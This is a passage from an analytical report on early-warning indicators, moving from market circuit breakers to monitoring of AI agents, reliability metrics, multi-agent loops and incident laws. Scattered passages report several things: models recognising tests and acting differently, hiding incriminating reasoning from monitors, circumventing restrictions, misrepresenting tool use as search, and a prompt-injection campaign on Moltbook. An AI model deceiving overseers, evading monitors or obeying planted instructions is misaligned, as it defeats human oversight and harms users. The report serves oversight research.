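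Mild responses can still fail. South Korea has a short trading pause called a sidecar, which comes before a full circuit breaker. When futures on the main Kospi share index move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading (automated trading of many shares at once) in that direction for five minutes (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). Other investors can keep trading.

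By 23 September 2026, the exchange had used the sidecar for the Kospi 49 times that year, compared with 26 times in 2008 (Im, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026). On two consecutive days in late July, shares kept falling after the pause until they triggered a full halt. On 6 November, the exchange halted the whole market for 20 minutes after the Kospi fell more than 8%. It was the tenth circuit breaker of the year (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

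Even if all ten halts followed a sidecar, most sidecars did not lead to a halt. That doesn't show the sidecars worked, because some followed price rises and many of the falls might have ended anyway. Lee reports that critics worry that orders pile up during the pause and that investors rush to trade before it starts. One market official said that frequent use had weakened the safeguard. The Korean rules date from 2001, and a 5% trigger may be too low for such a volatile year.

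Hong Kong's stock exchange restricts prices instead of stopping trading. When the price of a major share moves too far from its level five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a fixed price band. Investors can still sell during that time, so they have less reason to rush to sell before the restriction begins.

### Automatic rules and human judgement

People need discretion when the same trigger can have several causes. Im notes that a sidecar's trigger doesn't distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade. A count of backtesting exceptions likewise doesn't show whether a bad model or a pandemic caused them. Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working. He told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of this before the halts of March 2020, so the market might have coped without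 the halts.

Automatic rules can stop a system faster than people can. In March 2020, US stock exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities automatically, but CME Group had to halt its futures manually after a conference call. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that the manual halt took about a minute each time, while some 4,400 contracts traded. That delay did little damage, but Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute during its 2012 trading failure.

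Rules agreed in advance also limit the influence of people who would lose money if the system stopped. JPMorgan's executives raised a risk limit while their traders were breaching it. The regulators set a safeguard aside in 2020, but they had no trading profits at stake and excluded only three weeks of exceptions. Discretion is safer with people who don't benefit from continuing, especially if they have to record their reasons and set an end date.

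An organisation can make the first, reversible step automatic and leave steps with more serious consequences to people. It should also decide what happens if nobody responds in time. Payment software can usually stay paused until someone independent approves a restart. A stock market should normally reopen on schedule, because a long closure prevents investors from trading. A hospital ventilator must keep running while staff investigate.

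Staff need practice with both stopping and restarting. US exchanges take part in regular circuit breaker tests, but trading firms were still unsure about some procedures at the first halt in March 2020. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, nine days later. The MWCB Working Group attributed this partly to experience and partly to the more gradual fall in prices that day. It recommended that all US exchanges require their most important member firms to join at least one test a year.

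## Monitoring AI agents in use

The payment company in the last example could easily pause its software, but it also has to know when to do so. If the software is an AI agent, the company has plenty of records to help it decide. Suppose an agent that handles refunds reads a customer's message, looks up the order, gets no answer from the database, tries again, concludes that the shop owes the customer $80, and sends the money. The next day, an employee notices that the customer had already received a refund and cancels the second one.

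The log of this run can include every tool call (a request to another program, such as the database lookup), the retry, the time and cost, the agent's written reasoning, any approval or interruption by a person, and the cancelled refund. Everything except the cancelled refund is available almost immediately, but only the cancelled refund shows that the agent made a mistake. A slow database caused the retry, and the written reasoning may have looked sensible.

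Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want each log to record the system's configuration, what the agent read and changed, which permissions it had, and when people stepped in. They also want a measure of exposure, such as task-hours or tool calls, so that failures can be expressed as a rate. They illustrate this with tests of self-driving cars in California, where companies reported each time a car left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

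A model's developer often sees less of the record than the company using the model. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the developer cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into whole runs. It sees individual tool calls from thousands of customers, and can follow a task from start to finish only in its own products, such as the coding agent Claude Code.

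How quickly someone must read the log depends on what the agent can do. In 2025, researchers from companies, universities and non-profits called for automated monitors that watch an agent as it works and stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes these monitors as most necessary when the stakes are high, when nobody can undo the action, and when the agent can choose its own tools or keep memories between sessions. A weekly count of reversals may be enough for refunds that an employee can cancel, but it comes too late for a bank transfer that nobody can recall. However, monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and badly adjusted monitors can overwhelm people with alerts.

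### Running the same task five times

Two agents with the same success rate can need very different supervision. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and fails the other 20, while another succeeds in 80% of its attempts at each task. A company can avoid giving the first agent the 20 tasks it fails, but the second could fail at any task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, p, and average

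(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeded or failed at random would average 0.2, because some tasks would come out the same way by luck.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks in the first set, GAIA, require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second set, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The team used 26 of its original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Rabanser and colleagues computed twelve measures in four groups.

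| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How far success falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is |

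Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although the models became much more accurate. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible in GAIA's open-ended tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. They coped well with tool failures that the researchers deliberately introduced, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task.

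Recent models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. But on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they solved than to those they failed, and some of the newest models got worse. An operator needs that ability in a model to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. Their safety score can hide them too. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that does the worst possible damage in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. An operator should look at serious violations separately.

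These results come from two sets of tasks, each run with one software setup, and don't cover models released since, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They also come from repeated tests, whereas a real customer usually makes a request once. To use the measures in a live system, an operator would have to keep a fixed set of tasks and rerun it regularly. Rabanser and colleagues recommend such retesting because reliability can decline unnoticed as databases and tools change. The set has to be fairly large, because with 26 tasks run five times each, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75% could easily be luck.

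### Comparing runs with one another

Most of an agent's daily work, unlike a fixed set of tasks, has no known answers to check it against. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried to detect problems without such answers by measuring how much an agent's behaviour varied from run to run.

Their agent checked invented financial documents for an audit. They created a set of ten documents for each of 120 fictional companies, made second versions of 100 of these sets, each with one error added, and ran the agent on all 220 sets. The agent was deliberately unfinished. It treated every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents never received any.

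Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings from the logs. For each type of monitor, the researchers used the coefficient of variation to measure how much the number of findings varied between runs.

| What the monitors looked for | Findings per run | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted data that the document did not support | 45.7 | 0.02 |
| Runs that were unusual compared with other runs | 0.44 | 1.25 |
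| Documents that the agent had not processed | 1 | 0.00 |

A value near zero points to a fixed defect, because the same thing goes wrong every time. In the first row, the agent habitually treated everything as an invoice. In the last row, the test itself was faulty because the simulator counted hidden system files as documents. A monitor can therefore detect a constant fault without knowing any correct answers, but someone still has to find its source.

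The high value in the middle row, 1.25, is less informative because it mainly reflects how rare these findings were. If rare findings occur independently, at an average of 0.44 per run, chance alone produces a coefficient of variation of about 1/√0.44, or 1.5.

Boston and colleagues had expected variation to distinguish the runs with errors from the clean ones, but the monitors behaved the same way in both. The researchers conclude that the larger defects hid the errors, which is plausible. However, this agent had no working way to compare documents, so the experiment can't show whether variation would reveal mistakes by an agent that works. The researchers predict that variation might do so once the defects are fixed.

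One monitor may have been unable to raise an alarm. It flagged a value only if it was more than three standard deviations above the average for the same run. In a batch of ten, no value can be more than about 2.85 standard deviations from the average, because an extreme value also raises the average and the standard deviation. This monitor contributed none of the 10,453 findings. A company that saw only this clean record might have been reassured, so every new monitor is worth testing with an obvious fault.

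The researchers also sorted the findings by severity and sent only 243 to people, a 43-fold reduction. Of these, 220 came from the hidden files and 23 from elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that the important findings were among the 243, and the shorter list helps only if they were. The advice to start monitoring early is better supported, because anyone who saw the same 45 or so complaints in every run on the first day would have had good reason to repair the agent before relying on it.

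### Approvals and interruptions

People who work with an agent also leave evidence whenever they approve, reject or interrupt something. In Anthropic's data from Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, users also interrupt the agent more often, going from 5% of its turns to about 9%.

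Anthropic interprets the approvals and interruptions together as a change of method, in which experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. Viewed alone, the approvals might suggest that users were becoming complacent, and the interruptions that the agent was getting worse. Anthropic's interpretation fits the data, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and some may simply be changing a default setting they dislike.

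The number of interruptions is harder to use as a warning sign because users also interrupt when the agent has done nothing wrong. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% of cases users had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. An operator who records the reason for each interruption can track the corrections separately.

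A second measure can also help explain why people intervene less. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. That could mean that the agent was working better or that staff were paying less attention, as with the insurer's reviewer. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the first explanation. However, Anthropic used Claude to decide which tasks had succeeded, so the evidence is weaker than if people had judged the results.

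Approvals of single actions seem to be a poor indicator of how carefully users check an agent's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate is partly justified, because most single actions are harmless. But when Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the requests, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught it. The rejection rate for plans is probably a better indicator, since people appear to read plans before answering. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so they produce few approvals to count.

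On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, so a change in the number of user approvals after that date would reflect the new default and be little evidence of how closely users were paying attention. The check also provides a new measure, the number of blocked actions. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Each block is either a false alarm or something like a near miss, and unlike a pilot's report, it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to file it.

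### Forecasts that developers can check

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a form of outcomes analysis for new models. Researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last answer, have the new model write a replacement, and measure how often it does something unwanted. This rate is their forecast, which they compare with the rate in real conversations after the new model's release.

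*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across several releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts.

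The method did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The two were about equally accurate overall, with the simulation closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The simulation did better mainly where rates changed substantially, and was closer in 8 of 11 such cases. These cases matter most for a warning, but nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change.

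The simulation's worst forecast was of how often the AI would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They think engineers can reduce these differences.

An AI model did the counting both before and after release. If the model misses a kind of misbehaviour, it will do so both times, and the forecast will look accurate. JPMorgan's backtests had a similar weakness when the traders valued their own positions.

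OpenAI simulated its next model, GPT-5.5, by having it replay 120,000 agent tasks that employees had given to GPT-5.4. Another AI model imitated the tools, so nothing could affect live systems. As a check, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 itself and found rates close to the real ones. This suggests that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

Neither kind of simulation can find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

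Long tasks create another gap in monitoring, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. Its monitors had judged actions one at a time, so it built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It tried the new safeguards on replays of earlier failures, then restored limited access. The lead time was long enough in this case because few people had access and OpenAI was watching closely.

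By September 2026 OpenAI was monitoring all use of GPT-6 Astra that involved tools, including use by customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. As with near-miss reports, fewer flags could mean that there was less misbehaviour or that less of it was detected. Astra also did better in other tests of whether it respects limits, so a real improvement seems likely, though its size is harder to know. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

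Anthropic publishes a similar figure for its own internal use of its models. In July it reported that Opus 5 had tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in September it gave the same upper limit for unwanted workarounds by Mythos 5.1. A completion is a single response by the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one run. If a run had 200 completions, each with an independent risk of 0.01%, about 2% of runs would contain such an event. The true rate may be well below the limit, but readers need to know the number of completions per run to interpret the figure.

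### What 10,000 runs a week can show

Suppose the refund agent completes 10,000 runs a week, and employees normally reverse 2% of its decisions. The company expects 200 reversals a week. If runs are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

The company sets an alarm at 242 reversals, three standard deviations above the average.

| True reversal rate | Expected reversals a week | Chance of an alarm that week |
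|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (normal) | 200 | 0.2% |
| 2.2% | 220 | 7% |
| 2.5% | 250 | 71% |
| 3.0% | 300 | Over 99.9% |

The alarm goes off falsely about once in ten years and catches a rise to 2.5% in about 70% of the weeks when one is present. If such a rise were present in one week out of 50, about 88% of alarms would be correct, compared with 1.8% in the first worked example. The alarm takes about 14 weeks on average to catch a rise to 2.2%. A cumulative sum chart, like the one for loan defaults, would catch it in five or six weeks with the same rate of false alarms.

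Real reversals are unlikely to be independent, because one broken database can spoil hundreds of runs in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues found that the variance in the records of self-driving cars was 1.1 to 3.0 times what independent events would produce. After they allowed for this, an apparent improvement in Waymo's cars was no longer distinguishable from chance. If the refund agent's reversals had three times the expected variance, the alarm at 242 would go off falsely about twice a year. The company could avoid this by raising the limit to 273, but it would then catch a rise to 2.5% in only about 20% of weeks.

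A weekly total can also hide a problem in one kind of task. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 runs involve cancelled flights, and their reversal rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The total rises only from 200 to 210, well within normal variation. Counted separately, reversals for cancelled flights rise from 10 to 20, more than three standard deviations above normal. But if the company watches 20 such groups and sets each alarm at 20 reversals, it can expect about three false alarms a year.

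Rare disasters are much harder to rule out than a rise in common errors. Suppose the company wants to show that the agent does something disastrous, such as emptying a customer's account, in fewer than 1 run in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of no disaster in n runs would be

(1 − 0.00001)^n.

This falls to 5% when n is about 300,000, so the company needs about 30 weeks of runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. If one disaster occurs, it needs about 474,000 runs in total, with no second disaster.

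Even that is a weak assurance, because at 10,000 runs a week, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means about five disasters a year. To show that disasters happen less than once every two years on average, the company would need about six years of runs without one.

A company using an AI agent can learn more by counting the steps that come before a disaster, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Suppose the agent tries to pay the wrong account in 1 run out of 1,000, and an automatic check misses 1% of these attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives one wrong payment per 100,000 runs. The company sees about ten attempts a week, so it would soon notice if they doubled. It would have to measure the 1% separately, for example by planting errors. The estimate also covers only the kind of disaster that someone has thought of.

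### What each older indicator needs

The reversal alarm worked in the example because the agent stayed the same, employees found its mistakes, and thousands of runs were similar enough to count together. The older indicators depend on such conditions too, and some also need a slow approach to failure or a system that doesn't react to measurement.

| Indicator | What it needs most | What a single agent deployment offers |
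|---|---|---|
| Slower recovery | A long, stable record and a gradual decline | Frequent updates, and failures that can appear at once |
| One-sided activity, as in VPIN | Many participants who affect one another | One agent's decisions, which may lean one way for good reasons |
| Outcomes analysis | Prompt outcomes from an independent source | Good outcomes for some code and payments, few for advice |
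| Near-miss reports | Someone or something that notices, and a count of runs | Complete logs and automatic blocks, but unclear definitions |
| Overrides and reversals | People who still check | Plenty of data, often from people who check less over time |

Model updates are the most common threat to a stable baseline. Williams and colleagues studied four successive OpenAI models in use between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every two months. A company that switched to each new model would collect about 90,000 runs before the next change. Even if none of those runs ended in disaster, the company could show only that the disaster rate was below about 1 in 30,000. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid after a change to the model, the instructions or a tool. On a strict reading, any such change restarts the 30-week count.

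The users can change too. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suspects that new users were part of the reason for the decline, because the user base doubled between January and mid-February. An operator who treated shorter turns as a sign of trouble could have raised a false alarm.

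A company can avoid relying on an old baseline by running the old and new versions of an agent side by side. If it randomly assigns half of the refund requests to each version, changes in customers affect both. After three weeks, with 15,000 runs each, the difference between rates of 2% and 2.5% would be about three standard deviations. This comparison shows whether the new version is worse than the old one, but it doesn't reveal faults that both share.

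Outcomes are easiest to determine where somebody can test the work. People can test software by running it, which may be one reason nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample come from software engineering. Checking an agent's audit or legal opinion can take as much expertise as producing it. Backtesting could use the agent's stated confidence as the forecast and check whether jobs it rates at 90% succeed nine times out of ten.

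The refund agent completes 250 runs in little more than four hours, while a trading desk needs a year to collect 250 daily results. But an agent's runs are harder to compare, because they can range from a simple refund to a disputed contract, whereas a bank compares one portfolio with one forecast each day. Grouping similar tasks makes the comparisons fairer but leaves fewer events in each group.

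Slower recovery is hard to use as a warning sign for a more basic reason. If an agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, a disturbance in one run can't carry over to the next, so autocorrelation has no reason to rise. It could rise in an agent with lasting memory, or in a backlog of unfinished work. Even then, nine weekly readings between updates would be far too few to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.8. An operator could instead measure recovery directly, as Dai and colleagues did with salt. Rabanser and colleagues already make tools fail on purpose and record whether the agent still succeeds. Also recording how many extra steps the agent needs would measure its recovery.

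Many agent failures also arrive too suddenly for such a measure. The calculator habit was new in GPT-5.1, so users encountered it as soon as they got the new model. Slower changes often occur in the people overseeing the agents. Unapproved actions rose gradually over hundreds of sessions, and Anthropic's paid testers gradually caught fewer dangerous commands, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A company looking for signs of slow-building failure may find more in its reviewers' records than in its agent's.

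One-sided activity is the weakest of these warning signs in a single deployment. One-sided trading can drive market makers out of a market, but a refund agent that approves 90% of requests has no similar effect and may be right to approve them. The debate over VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading, is still a useful reminder to account for volume, because tool errors per day rise when an agent is busier, even if its error rate hasn't changed.

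The last requirement is the hardest to check. Taking an oil sample doesn't change the moisture in an electrical transformer, but AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled nearly all of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Real or realistic traffic therefore gives more trustworthy measurements than obvious tests. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could improve reliability scores without removing the causes of failure. If a developer trains a model until a monitor stops raising flags, the absence of flags is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and the operator needs another measure that wasn't used in training.

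## Incidents and interactions that no single operator can see

A company can read every log of its refund agent and still miss a failure that depends on other companies' agents. Two agents may each follow sensible rules and still push each other into a harmful loop. Many companies may also build their agents on the same AI model, which then makes the same mistake at all of them. In both cases, each company's records can look normal, so someone has to combine records from several companies to notice the problem. Incident reports could supply some of those records, but the main AI laws mostly require a report only after serious harm.

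### Loops between agents of different firms

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon offered copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book, at prices that their software updated once a day. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, explain what happened. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the other seller's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other program charged 1.270589 times the cheapest price, perhaps because that seller did not own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone placed an order. The higher price therefore grew each day by a factor of

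0.9963 × 1.270589 = 1.2659.

At that rate, a price of $100 passes $1,000 after ten days and $20 million after 52 days. The actual price reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed.

If one rule multiplies the price by a and the other by b, the price keeps rising whenever ab is greater than 1. Neither seller could calculate ab, because each knew only one of the numbers. But either seller could have stopped the loop with a simple price limit, without understanding why the price was rising.

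Some loops leave less of a trace in any one firm's records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a market in which AI agents shop for insurance or electricity on behalf of consumers. Suppose three electricity suppliers each serve 100,000 households, and one cuts its price by 2%. Overnight, the agents of the other 200,000 households switch to it. The supplier has to buy extra power at short notice, so its software raises the price. The agents then move together to the next cheapest supplier, which has the same problem. Every agent saves its household money at each step, and every supplier responds to its real costs. A supplier would notice the surge in customers, but would not know whether it came from ordinary demand or from thousands of agents following the same rule.

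Sometimes the operators benefit from the loop. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that after stations adopted pricing software, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors. The programs could not communicate directly, but each could have learned separately that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise. Drivers paid for the higher margins, so a station that monitored only its own results would have seen an improvement.

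Simulations suggest that AI agents can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), agents selling goods in a simulated marketplace undercut one another until they were selling below cost. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a simulated crash from 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 flash crash, to 17.3%. Nobody had attacked or tampered with the agents. The simulation shows how much damage such agents could do if they all sold into a fall, but not how many real agents would. *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet studied the effect of many AI agents on a market at scale.

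### The same error at every firm

Suppose five employers each use AI to screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the suitable ones. The harm to applicants depends on whether the employers' errors are independent.

| | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants that each employer rejects | 10% | 10% |
| Average wrong rejections per suitable applicant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
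| Suitable applicants that all five reject | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

An employer that checks its own error rate gets the same result whether the five employers use separate models or share one. But if they share a model that treats an application the same way every time, all five reject the same one in ten suitable applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes this problem, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, and recommends measuring how often all the employers fail the same person as well as how often each one fails.

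Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm makes it more likely that someone will be shut out everywhere. The table's first column is unrealistic because separate models make many of the same errors, which is one reason to take their doubt seriously. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If they picked at random from three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. In practice, the choice is therefore between one shared model and several similar ones, and a sufficiently accurate shared model might shut out fewer people.

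This similarity also weakens the common safeguard of using a second agent to check the first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail on the same inputs. When they do, the second check adds little.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far the problem extends across different models. They gave seven models the same 64 invented market situations and recorded how much each would buy or sell. For each model they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. They then calculated how strongly the remainder was correlated between models. If N traders each have a remainder with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

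(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same. In this experiment σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. A hundred such traders would cancel one another's quirks only about as well as two independent traders would.

More capable models were more strongly correlated, and two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. A firm that buys from a different vendor to avoid making the same mistakes as its competitors may therefore gain less than it expects. But the evidence is limited, because seven models give only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The situations also included price trends and analysts' views, so the models may be correlated partly because they reacted sensibly to the same information. Weaker models may have been more erratic, which would lower their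 correlation with the other models.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price tracked the asset's true value more closely as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

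Each of these markets contained copies of a single model, and the researchers ran each version only three times. All the traders read the same false comments, so different models might have made the same mistake, and the result shows the danger of shared information at least as much as the danger of a shared model. But a trader's firm would not have found the cause by comparing its own agents with one another, since they would all have agreed.

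### The population-scale monitoring gap

Reid and colleagues use the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for when an organisation can see everything its own agents do, but not the wider pattern they are part of. Better logs at one organisation don't close this gap, because the fault lies in how agents from different organisations affect one another.

How hard the gap is to close depends on who governs the agents. If one organisation runs them all, it can monitor them together. If several organisations use a shared marketplace, the marketplace can require them to report incidents and can watch for warning signs, such as prices moving at the same time or many agents switching supplier together. On the open internet, agents interact without a shared platform, so nobody automatically has the data or the authority to collect it. Reid and colleagues think methods for monitoring these settings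 are at an early stage.

An attack on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how little each organisation might see. Reid and colleagues report that researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions in posts, so that any agent reading the posts would carry them out. A company whose agent obeyed might notice one unexpected request to an outside program, while another company might notice that its agent had followed a strange account. Neither would have much reason to investigate unless it learned what the other had noticed.

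Testing every combination of agents in advance is not practical. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents make 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. Chiodo and Müller point out that halving the number of systems cuts the number of pairs to about a quarter. They propose public registers of automated systems, licences for those who build and deploy them, and monitoring requirements.

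### What could be measured in common

The simplest measure is concentration, meaning how far a group of firms depends on the same model. If three models run 60%, 30% and 10% of the agents in a market, the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same one is

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

The calculation should weight the agents by what they control, because one person can run many of them. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers traced them to only about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person.

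Measuring concentration would miss the similarity that Ross and colleagues found between different companies' models. Their method would detect it without confidential data from customers. A regulator could give several firms' agents the same test cases and compare the answers. It could also send every employer the same 1,000 fictitious job applications from suitable candidates and count the applications that all of them reject.

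| Measure | Who could hold the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration on one model | Industry supervisors or model developers | Different models can make the same errors |
| Similar decisions in test cases | A regulator or testing institute | Agents may behave differently in real use |
| Test applicants that every firm rejects | A regulator | Agents may recognise the test |
| Prices or purchases that change together | A marketplace or exchange | Agents may be reacting correctly to the same news |

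The last weakness resembles the one that undermined VPIN, which rose whenever trading was busy. The people running a marketplace would need to know how often its agents' prices normally move together before treating such movements as a warning.

Bank supervisors may be the closest to having the data on concentration. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks how they use advanced AI models, including whether they use Chinese technology and can control increasingly autonomous systems. If the regulators recorded the answers in a common format, they could count how many banks depend on each model, although the OCC's framework for examiners avoids requiring banks to add up their AI risks.

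The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to 31 August 2026 to judge how well 24 countries were prepared for AI risks. Only six had fairly stable arrangements for registering AI systems, auditing their activity and detecting anomalies.

### What the incident laws require

Incident reports could reveal a shared failure if several firms described it in similar terms. Whether they have to report it depends on how the law defines an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

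SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
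- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set much higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers.

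| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Main trigger | The four incidents listed above | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
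| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A state AI office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| Near misses | Only certain kinds of deception | Only certain kinds of deception | Not covered |

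Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may find near misses in a developer's records that the law didn't require anyone to report and that nobody passed on.

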